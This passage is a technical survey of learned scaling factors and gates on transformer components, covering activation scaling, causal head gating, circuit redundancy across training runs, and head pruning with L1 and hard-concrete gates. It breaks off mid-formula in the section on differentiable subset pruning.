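The best-known map from activation scaling shows the scalars for the residual stream of GPT-2 XL on a sentence about Anne and Tom, where "Tom" is the right answer. The scalars are positive at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and negative at "Anne". As $\beta$ moves from −1 to 1, the logits of the two names cross.

It is tempting to conclude that layers 15 to 20 do something important at "Tom", or that later heads receive a stronger signal from that position. Layer normalisation rules out the second reading and weakens the first. Let $h$ be the stream at one position and $k$ a positive multiplier. The next attention block normalises the stream before reading it, so it reads the same vector as before and writes the same output $a$. The stream is now

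$$kh+a=k\left(h+\tfrac{a}{k}\right),$$

and the next normalisation removes the outer $k$. The same happens at every later layer. Multiplying the stream by $k$ is therefore equivalent to leaving it alone and dividing everything that later layers write at that position by $k$.

For example, if the stream is $(3,0)$ and a later contribution is $(0,4)$, their sum normalises to $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Doubling the stream first gives $(6,4)$, which normalises to $(0.83,\,0.55)$. Halving the later contribution instead gives $(3,2)$, which normalises to the same vector.

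A positive scalar at "Tom" in layer 15 thus preserves what the stream already held there and dilutes what comes afterwards. Later heads that read from "Tom" receive a vector of the usual length but with a different mix of contents. The useful content may have entered the stream many layers before layer 15. Scalars in neighbouring layers also compound. If each of the layers from 15 to 20 had a scalar of 0.1, the contents of the stream at layer 15 would grow by a factor of $1.1^6$, about 1.77, while the output of layer 20 would grow by a factor of only 1.1. After the last layer, a positive multiplier has no effect because the final normalisation cancels it.

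Scalars on the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs are easier to interpret because each one changes a single contribution to the residual stream. Stoehr and colleagues used those outputs for most of their measurements.

### Comparison with steering vectors

Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling factors with steering vectors trained with the same objective at the same locations in GPT-2 small. They varied the margin and the weights of the two other terms, then examined the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. On the trade-off between flipping the answer and faithfulness, each method produced about half of the frontier. Steering vectors were usually more effective on the training prompts but lost more of that effectiveness on the test prompts, as one would expect from a method with many more trainable parameters.

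Scalars supplied about 85 per cent of the frontier for the trade-off between flipping the answer and changing little. Some of this lead comes from how minimality is measured. The measure counts every trained value that is not negligible, so changing one location in GPT-2 small counts as one for a scalar but as many as 768 for a steering vector. The L1 penalty also applies to each entry of a vector separately, so it does not specifically encourage the vectors to concentrate in a few locations. A fairer test of localisation would count locations and penalise each vector's overall length.

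The comparison shows that changing the strength of existing outputs is often enough to flip an answer on these tasks. But the tasks are small and synthetic, and the largest model that Stoehr and colleagues tested, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights. The margin, the penalty's strength and the length of training all affect how many locations the map highlights.

### Scalars that depend on the activation

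Because ordinary activation scalars are tied to fixed token positions, Stoehr and colleagues also trained a dynamic version, which computes the scalar from the activation itself:

$$\alpha=g^\top\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Each layer has one trained vector $g$ per output type, and the same vector applies at every token position. The scalar is large and positive when $h$ points in the direction of $g$, negative when it points the opposite way, and near zero when the two are nearly orthogonal. In effect, $g$ detects relevant activations wherever they occur. On prompts of varying length, the dynamic version still picked out the right answer when the answer's position changed.

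To test transfer, Stoehr and colleagues trained all three methods on country-capital conflicts in GPT-2 small, then evaluated them on new countries and on a new template of the same length. The scores below are the negative of the main loss term with a margin of zero, so a score of 0 means every answer flipped in both directions.

| Method | Training prompts | Test prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
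| Fixed scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

Fixed scalars have the worst score in every column, including the training prompts, so much of their poor result on the new template comes from failing to fit the task in the first place. Their score fell by 1.67 from the training prompts to the new template, compared with 2.10 for steering vectors and 1.99 for dynamic scalars. It is unclear how much of any method's steering effect remained on the new template, because the comparison has no score for the untouched model. That score would be minus the average size of the model's logit difference.

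The dynamic version makes a more complicated map than fixed scalars do. In GPT-2 small, it trains 18,432 numbers for the attention and MLP outputs, whereas a 19-token prompt needs 456 fixed scalars. A detector can also respond to information in an activation that the model itself does not use, so its scalars depend partly on a computation that training the detector has added.

Scalars that depend on the input also did better in a much larger test. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains multipliers to make chat models refuse harmful requests. For each selected head, it computes one positive multiplier per prompt token from the head's query vector. Across five models with 7 to 27 billion weights, the average refusal rate was 71.2 per cent without any scaling, 82.9 per cent with fixed multipliers and 96.6 per cent with input-dependent ones. The input-dependent version has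 more trainable numbers per head, so its flexibility across prompts may not be the only reason for the gain.

Obidov and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each coordinate of a head's output. The refusal rate hardly changed (96.2 per cent), but the models answered fewer harmless requests, 95.9 per cent instead of the 97.7 per cent with one multiplier per head. One multiplier per head was therefore enough here, and the number of heads scaled mattered more. In tests with several amounts of training data, scaling 1 per cent of the heads gave an average refusal rate of 81.7 per cent, while scaling 20 per cent gave 98.1, so a very sparse mask would have missed much of what scaling could achieve.

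### Agreement with other attribution methods

Stoehr and colleagues compared their activation scaling map with three other ways of scoring locations. Activation patching measures the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, and attribution patching estimates that effect from gradients. Direct logit attribution measures how far an output points towards one answer and away from the other, excluding its effect through later layers. On a country-capital prompt, all four methods highlighted overlapping locations at important tokens such as the false capital, "London".

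They then replaced $\alpha$ with the other methods' scores and adjusted only $\beta$. Scores from activation patching and attribution patching flipped the answer, both on the original prompt and on a conflict about another country, but scores from direct logit attribution did not. The learned scalars should agree with attribution patching to some extent, since both methods use gradients of the logit difference with respect to activations. Unlike one-off scores, the learned scalars have a definite scale, because training requires them to flip the answer between $\beta=-1$ and $\beta=1$.

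The scalars also recovered individual heads that earlier researchers had found. In Pythia-1.4B, direct logit attribution identifies a "memory head", which promotes information learned in training over information in the prompt. Scalars trained at the last token position overlapped considerably with the attribution scores, but they also picked out heads in lower layers. This makes sense because lower heads can act through later ones, and direct logit attribution does not measure indirect effects.

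For the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" in GPT-2 small, the scalars and an earlier attribution method both singled out layer 11, head 8. This is probably L10H7 in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which counts from zero. That paper retests an experiment in which researchers picked influential heads by eye and multiplied their attention to a chosen token by 5. It calls the original choice of heads and factors somewhat arbitrary, and tries factors of 0, 5 and 50 in Llama 3.1 8B. Training the factors against a stated objective removes much of that arbitrariness, although researchers must still choose how to weight the objective's terms. The retest also found that support for the true fact was spread over more heads in Llama 3.1 8B, while a single head contributed heavily to the false claim.

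Agreement on a single prompt does not guarantee that a head keeps its sign on others. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) ranked "context heads", which favour what the prompt states, on prompts where a false answer replaces the true one. When the prompt supported the false answer with a coherent passage, half of the top context heads had the opposite effect and acted as memory heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from work on such role changes that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either the prompt or its memory. A head with a fixed positive scalar from one template could therefore oppose the right answer in another. The country-capital task uses short, bare contradictions, so it tests only a narrow range of these conflicts.

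### Learned multipliers in later work

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses learned scaling to decide where to fine-tune a model. It first trains a vector of multipliers for each head, with an L1 penalty, and selects the heads whose multipliers have moved furthest from 1. It then discards the multipliers and trains steering vectors at the selected heads. The selection uses only the size of the change, so it ignores whether a head was strengthened or weakened.

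With 3 per cent of the heads, this selection gave an average accuracy of 73.4 per cent across three models and three datasets, compared with 71.9 per cent for heads chosen with classifiers trained on their outputs and 69.4 per cent for random heads. For Llama 2-7B alone, average accuracy was 37.3 per cent before training, 68.8 per cent with random heads and 73.7 per cent with the selected ones. Learned scaling thus found better places to intervene, but fine-tuning with random heads still achieved 87 per cent of the selected heads' improvement on this model.

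The selected heads depended on the task. On questions that invite common misconceptions, using heads selected for another task lowered the score by up to 10 percentage points and was sometimes worse than using random heads. On a dataset about family relationships, the choice of heads made little difference.

Switching from multipliers to steering vectors is a weak point of this design, because the heads that respond best to scaling may not be the best places to add a vector. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) raise this objection in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, and train the selection together with the intervention. Each head has one gate for scaling and another for an added vector, and closing both leaves the head unchanged. With 200 training examples on Llama-3.1-8B, their method reached 70.6 per cent on commonsense reasoning, compared with 56.2 for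 LoFiT. It also improved results on Llama-3.1-70B. The added vectors contributed more than the scaling, as in the training scores of Stoehr and colleagues. Scaling is restricted to a head's existing directions, which is a handicap when teaching a model a task.

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025), which cites activation scaling as a precedent, tested learned multipliers on attention heads in four chat models. The multipliers blocked a particular attack more often than zeroing the same heads did, but they did more damage to other behaviour.

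In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) came closest to the original idea of one signed effect per component. They studied LongChat-7B, which often fails to find a number in a long text, and first removed its heads one at a time. Removing some heads raised accuracy and removing others lowered it, in extreme cases by about 20 percentage points or more. They then applied a scaling factor of 0.9 to all the heads whose removal had helped, and accuracy on texts of 31,000 tokens rose from 32 to 56 per cent. It rose further when they also applied a factor of 1.1 to the heads whose removal had hurt.

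Training all 1,024 multipliers together, one per head, on 50 synthetic examples raised accuracy to 80 per cent and barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. Lee and colleagues report the learning rate as their only setting, so the method has no sparsity penalty to keep the multipliers of unimportant heads at 1. Multipliers trained on finding the most common words in a text also helped with a similar word-counting task, but not with tracking the values of variables, even though both tasks require the model to retrieve information from a long text.

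## Telling needed components from irrelevant ones

A gate may end training near 1 because the task needs the component at full strength, or because the component has no effect on the task loss, so nothing moved the gate away from 1. SEAL's multipliers can't distinguish these two cases for any head that stayed close to 1.

A single penalty cannot separate needed, irrelevant and harmful components. A penalty that pushes gates towards 1 (untouched) leaves both needed and irrelevant components near 1, while one that pushes gates towards 0 (removed) leaves both irrelevant and harmful components near 0. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) therefore train attention-head gates under each penalty and compare the results. A head is needed if its gate stays near 1 under both penalties, harmful if it stays near 0 under both, and irrelevant if it follows the penalty.

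### Two fits from one starting point

Each head has a gate between 0 and 1, with zero as the reference value. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;\,G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}),$$

where $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate on head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $y$ is the target text for prompt $x$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a gate back into the unrestricted number $s$ behind it. The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. In the second term, a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. The push stops once $s$ reaches a fixed limit.

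The loss needs only prompts and target texts, so the method works on material for which nobody could write matched counterfactual sentences, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. But anything that makes the target text more likely lowers the loss, so a head that only helps the model write grammatical English can look necessary, which doesn't happen with the logit difference. The loss also rewards a mask for outperforming the full model. Li and Janson wanted to avoid this, but it is useful here because the improvement shows which heads were hurting performance.

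Nam and colleagues first train the gates with $\lambda=0$, then start two more fits from the result. The fit with a positive $\lambda$ gives the gates $G^+$, and the fit with a negative $\lambda$ gives $G^-$. The suggested schedule in the method's PyPI package, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, is 500 updates without the penalty and 500 with it. Each fit trains only one number per head, so it takes minutes even on models with billions of weights.

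*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later application of the method, limits $s$ to ±4 and sets $\lambda$ to ±0.1. An irrelevant head's gate then ends at $\sigma(4)=0.98$ in the fit that pushes gates open and $\sigma(-4)=0.02$ in the fit that pushes them closed. Suppose instead that opening a head's gate $m$ from 0 to 1 lowers the task loss linearly by 1 nat. The task then pushes $s$ up with a force of $m(1-m)$, while the removal penalty pulls it down with a constant force of 0.1. Starting from an open gate, the two forces balance at $m=0.89$, so the gate stays mostly open.

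If the head lowered the loss by only 0.3 nats, the task's push could never exceed $0.3\times0.25=0.075$, and the gate would fall to 0.02. "Irrelevant" therefore includes heads that help a little. The cut-off in this example is 0.4 nats, and it increases with $\lambda$.

The balance also depends on where the gate starts. Below 0.11, $m(1-m)$ is again smaller than 0.1, so the removal fit would close the gate of even the head worth 1 nat if it began there. Nam and colleagues start both fits from the same point because otherwise $G^+$ and $G^-$ could differ for a head for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

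### The three roles

Nam and colleagues call needed heads facilitating and harmful heads interfering. They score facilitation as $G^-$, interference as $1-G^+$ and irrelevance as $G^+\times(1-G^-)$. With the settings above, one head of each kind scores as follows.

| Effect of opening the gate | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls by 1 nat | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
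| Loss rises by 1 nat | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| No change | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The irrelevance formula appears in one place in the paper with the two fits swapped, as $G^-\times(1-G^+)$. That product would be close to zero for all three heads in the table. It is large only for a head that closes despite pressure to stay open and opens despite pressure to close. This could happen if a head interferes while most other heads are active but becomes useful once they are switched off. Nam and colleagues report that the two fits occasionally diverge and suggest richer interactions between heads as a possible reason.

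The code's PyPI description swaps two of the paper's labels. It calls a head with a high $G^+$ and a low $G^-$ interfering, and a head with two low values irrelevant. Ren and colleagues also call the first combination interfering. By the paper's definitions, a reader who follows either source would mistake heads that make no difference for heads that do harm.

The mislabelling matters little in Ren and colleagues' own work, because they pool the two roles. They wanted to make models less confident in wrong answers, so they removed heads that facilitated confident errors along with heads that did not facilitate confident correct answers. With six to eight heads removed, calibration improved on three models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy held up. But they chose those heads by ranking the candidates by the higher of their two gate values. An irrelevant head has a value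 near 1 in one of the fits, so it ranks alongside the heads the model needs, which is the ambiguity the second fit was meant to remove.

### Testing the roles by ablation

Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, using mathematical problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax, and everyday reasoning. They fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each model and task pair.

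They then ranked the heads by each score. Working down each ranking in a model gated by $G^+$, they compared the log-probability of the target text with gates at 1 and at 0. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

The scores thus predict what happens in the gated model. They might predict less well in the intact model, because $G^+$ has already closed the gates of the harmful heads and a head's effect can depend on which other heads are active. The test also measures the same log-probability that training optimised, so it gives little evidence about whether the roles carry over to other measures of performance.

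Mathematics used far more of the heads than the other tasks. With a threshold of 0.5, 52.6 per cent of heads were facilitating for mathematics, compared with 25.6 per cent for syntax and 27.4 per cent for everyday reasoning. The shares of irrelevant heads were 39.0, 63.0 and 64.6 per cent respectively. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of mathematics, which needs many steps of computation.

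The length of the answers may also contribute. As written, the formula sums the task loss over all target tokens, but the penalty does not grow with length. A head that improves each token by 0.01 nats reduces the loss by 0.02 nats on a two-token answer and by 2 nats on a 200-token solution. With $\lambda=\pm0.1$, only the second reduction would keep the head's gate open. A worked solution also requires several skills, including understanding English, doing the mathematics and writing formulas in LaTeX, and a head that helps with any of them counts as facilitating.

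The shares hardly varied between the four models. Nam and colleagues report that correlations between the models' head scores were at least 0.949 and averaged 0.992. The models have different numbers of heads, so these correlations presumably measure how similarly the scores are distributed. They do not show that corresponding heads play the same role in different models.

### Roles that change from run to run

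A head often had different roles in repeated fits of the same model on the same task. Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten seeds, but few had the same role in every seed. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all seeds | Facilitating in any seed | Interfering in all seeds | Interfering in any seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
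| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Everyday reasoning | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

If each syntax run picked 25.6 per cent of the heads at random, about 95 per cent of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten runs and almost none in all ten. The actual figures are about 70 per cent and 1 per cent, so the runs share some structure, but not much. If each mathematics run picked 52.6 per cent of the heads at random, only 0.2 per cent would be facilitating in all ten runs. The actual share is at least 90 times as large.

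The toy model with two interchangeable heads shows how redundancy can produce such results. Suppose the shared starting point has $s=3$ for the first head and $s=1$ for the second, giving gates of 0.95 and 0.73. As before, the removal penalty lowers the gates until they sum to 1. Both values of $s$ fall equally, so training stops at $s=1$ and $s=-1$, with gates of 0.73 and 0.27.

In the other fit, both gates rise to 0.98. The first head therefore has a facilitation score of 0.73, while the second has a facilitation score of 0.27 and an irrelevance score of 0.72. A seed that swaps the starting values also swaps the heads' roles. The network has two sufficient sets, each containing one head.

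Nam and colleagues combine the seeds into an "always" map, which shows each head's lowest score across the seeds, and an "any" map, which shows its highest. If each of the two toy heads wins half the time, the chance that one of them wins all ten runs is about 0.2 per cent. The "always" map will therefore almost certainly show neither head as facilitating, even though removing both would destroy the behaviour, while the "any" map will show both, even though either one is enough.

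Adding a third head that the behaviour can't do without makes the difference clearer. Let the strength of the behaviour be

$$m_3\,\min(m_1+m_2,\;1).$$

The "always" map now contains only the third head, which does nothing by itself. This map lists the heads that every fitted solution used. The "any" map contains all three heads, because each was used in at least one solution. Neither map is necessarily a set of heads that the model needs to perform the task. Both also depend on the number of runs, since another seed can only remove heads from the "always" map and add heads to the "any" map.

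Redundancy of this kind does not explain why more than half the heads interfere with syntax in at least one run, but a different toy example can. If two heads each supply the right amount of a signal, both together supply too much, and closing either gate improves the result. One run would then mark the first head as interfering, and the next run would mark the second. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

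Some of the variation could come from noise in training. Heads whose usefulness is close to the cut-off set by $\lambda$ can land on either side of it by chance, even when no other set of heads replaces them. Counting role changes can't distinguish this from redundancy. That requires testing whether each of the different sets can do the task.

### Several sets that each do the task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran such a test on GPT-2 with masks over the connections between components. They trained one mask for the indirect-object task, then a second with an added penalty for reusing connections from the first. Using either set alone, with everything else zeroed, GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one on every example. The sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1 per cent of their union. Random sets of those sizes would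 share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

Training without the added penalty also produced different solutions. Twenty masks trained from random starting points averaged 99.95 per cent accuracy and about 987 connections. Only 20 connections were common to all twenty masks, 0.3 per cent of the 6,560 that appeared in at least one.

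The loss affects how much the runs agree. Chen and colleagues used another method of training masks over connections to compare a loss that matched the full model's whole output distribution with one that scored only the task's answer. The lowest overlap between any two runs was 34 per cent with the first loss and 6.4 per cent with the second. Causal head gating scores only the target text, so a loss based on the full model's predictions might make the roles assigned to heads more stable. However, it would also penalise the improvements over the full model that reveal interfering heads.

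A core of 11 connections common to many runs achieved over 90 per cent accuracy by itself, and a search within it found three that reached 86.7 per cent. An "always" map can therefore be a working mechanism, though it was not one in the example with three heads. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three connections from the otherwise complete model, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, but it fell to about 31 per cent when they removed any two.

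The two-headed toy model behaves the same way, which is odd because its three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Cutting any link already breaks the chain, so the further damage from a second cut must come from other routes through the same components.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give evidence that differences between circuits do not always reflect differences in computation. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using rare words in some runs and common ones in others. The circuits differed in structure across groups of words and across repeated runs on the same group. Yet connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent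 of the circuits' performance. They searched for circuits by removing connections one at a time rather than by training gates, but the difficulty of choosing between redundant parts is the same with both methods.

They suggest keeping the connections that most runs select, a compromise between keeping only those selected in every run and keeping those selected in any run. This doesn't fully solve the problem for interchangeable parts. In the two-head toy model, a majority rule would keep one head if the runs split six to four and neither if they split five to five.

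Combining more runs makes the final map more repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines 1,000 runs, each with random deletions from the data, into one circuit for an image classifier. Across 40 repetitions of the whole procedure, any two circuits overlapped by more than 95 per cent, even for the least stable of 100 image classes. This stability does not imply that the model has only one sufficient set of components, because an aggregate of 1,000 runs should vary little however much the individual runs disagree.

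### Agreement with causal mediation analysis

As an independent check, Nam and colleagues compared their scores with results from causal mediation analysis, in this case activation patching between matched prompts. They used the three-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model and two kinds of task.

In the first kind of task, the model saw ten worked examples of a simple task, such as giving the antonym of a word, and had to answer an eleventh question. Nam and colleagues hid the task by shuffling the answers among the examples, then restored one head's normal output at a time and looked for heads that brought back the right answer. In the second kind, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB, and patching identified heads that represented the pattern, applied it or retrieved the actual word.

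The heads that patching identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest ($p < 10^{-8}$ for the first kind of task and $p < 10^{-15}$ for the second). The comparison used each head's highest score over ten or twenty fits, to allow for heads that belong to only some of the sufficient sets. Taking the highest score produces an "any" map, and in the main experiments such maps mark most heads as facilitating. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a particular head, even though the two groups' averages clearly differ.

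Nam and colleagues expect causal head gating to flag most of the heads that patching flags, but not the reverse. They think patching misses many relevant heads but seldom flags irrelevant ones, while causal head gating seldom misses relevant heads but flags many irrelevant ones. Patching can also show what a head does, because the experimenter designs each pair of prompts around one possible function, whereas a facilitation score shows only that the head helps.

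### Separating examples from instructions

To answer an antonym question after ten worked examples, a model has to work out that the task is antonyms and then produce one. Ordinary causal head gating gives a single map for both steps. Nam and colleagues separate them by training one mask to preserve a version of the task while destroying another. In one version the model infers the task from ten examples, and in the other it receives a written instruction and a single example. The contrastive loss is

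$$\mathcal L(G;\,D_{\text{retain}},\lambda)-\mathcal L(G;\,D_{\text{forget}},\lambda),$$

with a negative $\lambda$ to favour removal. The minus sign means that training lowers the loss on the prompts to retain and raises it on the prompts to forget. Taken literally, the formula has no sparsity penalty, because the same penalty appears in both terms and cancels. Since Nam and colleagues specify the sign of $\lambda$, they presumably mean to apply the penalty once.

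The experiment used six word tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each mask was trained on five of them, and the sixth was used only for testing. A mask that had only disabled the vocabulary of the training tasks would leave performance on the sixth intact in both formats.

The forgetting carried over to a sixth task. When the masks destroyed learning from examples on five tasks, accuracy on the sixth task's example prompts fell to zero. Masks that destroyed instruction following likewise made accuracy collapse on the sixth task's instruction prompts.

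The masks were less reliable at preserving behaviour than at removing it. On the singular-to-plural task, a mask meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy on the example prompts only from 98 to 92 per cent, while accuracy on the instruction prompts fell from 98 per cent to zero. The reverse mask, meant to preserve accuracy on the instruction prompts, eliminated accuracy on the example prompts but also lowered accuracy on the instruction prompts from 98 to 21 per cent.

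Instruction following and learning from examples both survived well on only two of the six held-out tasks, English to French and past tense. Instruction following also survived well on capitals, and learning from examples also survived on capitalisation and plurals. Neither survived well on antonyms, the task that Nam and colleagues use to introduce the method.

One suggested explanation is that the heads that carry out a task may overlap with those that identify it, to a degree that varies with the task. The loss may also add to the damage. Once accuracy on the prompts to forget reaches zero, making the right answer less likely still lowers the loss. Training can therefore keep reducing retained performance even when further forgetting no longer changes any answer. Limiting the loss's second term, which rewards forgetting, would show how much of the drop to 21 per cent came from this.

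Removing heads can damage one behaviour and spare another even when their circuits overlap. If learning from examples uses heads A and B, and following instructions uses heads B and C, removing A disables the first and leaves the second intact. The successful cases therefore show only that each format relies on some heads that the other can do without.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found such a partial overlap by a different method. They ranked heads by how much restoring each head's usual output helped the model do a task the prompt no longer specified, then compared the top 20 for examples with the top 20 for instructions. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama models with three billion weights and four in models with eight billion. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average.

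Davidson and colleagues also found an asymmetry between heads selected with instructions and heads selected with examples. They summed the heads' average outputs into a vector that leads the model to do the task when added to the residual stream. Accuracy mostly fell less when they used instruction-selected heads to build the vector from example prompts than when they used example-selected heads to build it from instruction prompts. The instruction-selected heads thus carry much of what the model infers from examples, while the example-selected heads carry less of what it learns from instructions.

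## Pruning with the same gates

One of the two fits in causal head gating closes every gate that isn't needed for the task. Engineers use the same kind of fit to make models smaller. A network with fewer parts uses less memory and runs faster, but only if the parts are removed from the network. If a head's gate is only set to zero, the computer still calculates the head's output and then multiplies it by zero.

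Michel and colleagues measured how much actually removing attention heads speeds up BERT, Google's 2018 language model. With half of its 144 heads deleted, BERT processed 17.5 per cent more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 1.9 per cent more when processing them one at a time.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as heads or neurons, and leaves ordinary, smaller matrices. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. It usually reduces accuracy less for the same number of weights removed, but the matrices stay the same size, with zeros in place of the removed weights, so they run faster only with special software or hardware.

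### Scaling factors in image networks

An early version of pruning with gates used numbers that the networks already had. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, pruned image classifiers channel by channel. A channel is one of the filtered versions of the image that a layer computes, and it plays roughly the role of a neuron. Most such networks apply batch normalisation to each channel:

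$$z=\gamma\,\hat z+b$$

Here $\hat z$ is the channel's activation after rescaling to a standard mean and spread, and $\gamma$ and $b$ are a trainable scaling factor and offset. Liu and colleagues added the L1 penalty $\lambda\sum|\gamma|$ to the training loss and trained the factors together with the weights. They then deleted the channels with the smallest factors and fine-tuned the remaining network, training it further to recover lost accuracy.

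On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing 70 per cent of the channels of a network called VGGNet cut its weights from 20.04 million to 2.30 million and its arithmetic by 51 per cent. Its error rate went from 6.34 to 6.20 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also explain why the factor's position matters. Without normalisation, training could halve a channel's factor and double the weights that feed the channel, leaving its output unchanged. The factor's size would then not indicate the channel's importance. Batch normalisation prevents this because it rescales the weights' output before multiplying it by $\gamma$.

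A similar exchange remains possible with the next layer. Halving $\gamma$ and $b$ and doubling the next layer's weights on that channel leaves the network's output unchanged, if halving the input to the nonlinear function in between also halves its output, as it does for ReLU. Freezing the weights rules out both exchanges, which is one reason gates on a frozen network are easier to interpret.

### The hard concrete gate

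The L1 penalty seldom sets gates to exactly zero, and it also shrinks gates that are clearly worth keeping. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted to penalise every non-zero gate equally, whatever its size. That penalty has no usable gradient, so they made the gates random and penalised the probability that each one is non-zero, which changes smoothly with a trainable parameter, $\log\alpha$.

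Each training step draws a new value for the gate. The draw starts with a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, which gives

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

Raising $\log\alpha$ makes large values of $s$ more likely. The temperature $\beta$, usually 2/3, controls how strongly the values crowd towards 0 and 1. They never reach either end, so the next step stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever sticks out:

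$$z=\min\big(1,\;\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

Take $\log\alpha=0$. A draw of $u=0.6$ gives $s=0.65$ and a gate of 0.68. With $u=0.9$, the stretched value is 1.06 and the gate is exactly 1. With $u=0.1$, the stretched value is −0.06 and the gate is exactly 0. The cut-off for a closed gate is $s=1/12$, which corresponds to $u=0.17$, so the gate is non-zero with probability 0.83. In general,

$$P(z\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right),$$

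which is $\sigma(1.6)=0.83$ in this case. By symmetry, the gate is exactly 1 with probability 0.17 and lies strictly between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66 per cent of draws.

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. If a gate is almost certain to be open, its probability is close to 1 and hardly changes with $\log\alpha$, so the penalty gives it almost no gradient.

Randomness also breaks a tie in the toy model with two interchangeable heads. Under the L1 penalty, gates of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) had the same loss of 0.1. If each gate is instead opened or closed by its own coin toss, both are closed in a quarter of the draws and the behaviour disappears, so the average loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Keeping one gate always open and the other closed still gives a loss of 0.1. The loss is now lower when training settles on a single head, but it is the same for either head.

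After training, each gate takes the fixed value $\min(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha)-0.1))$ instead of being drawn at random. A gate with $\log\alpha=-2.4$ is then exactly zero, but it was non-zero in 31 per cent of the training draws, so the final network differs slightly from the one that training optimised.

### Which attention heads a model can spare

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model and scored each result with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it.

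The other 88 heads can't necessarily all be removed at once. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model in order of gradient score, it could lose about 20 per cent of its heads, and BERT about 40 per cent, before performance dropped sharply. Removing heads in this order also worked better than ordering them by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put hard concrete gates on the heads of a trained English-to-Russian model and continued training with the penalty. With only ten of the 48 encoder heads, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Voita and colleagues trained the encoder's weights along with the gates but froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it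 couldn't take over the functions of the removed heads.

They had sorted the full model's heads by role. Positional heads attended mainly to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation. On the subtitles, for example, the best head connected objects to their verbs in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common distance between them. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When only 17 encoder heads were left, the model still had heads for all of these roles.

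### Setting the number of heads in advance

The penalty weight $\lambda$ gives only indirect control over how many heads remain, which is a problem for an engineer with a fixed memory limit. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) applied the method of Voita and colleagues to BERT in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11. At other values, the number fluctuated as $\lambda$ grew, and no penalty, however small, left more than 117 of the 144 heads.

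Their own method chooses exactly $K$ heads. Each head $h$ has a trainable weight $w_h$, to which the method adds noise from the Gumbel distribution:

$$r_h=w_h-\log(-\log u_h),\qquad u_h\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}$$

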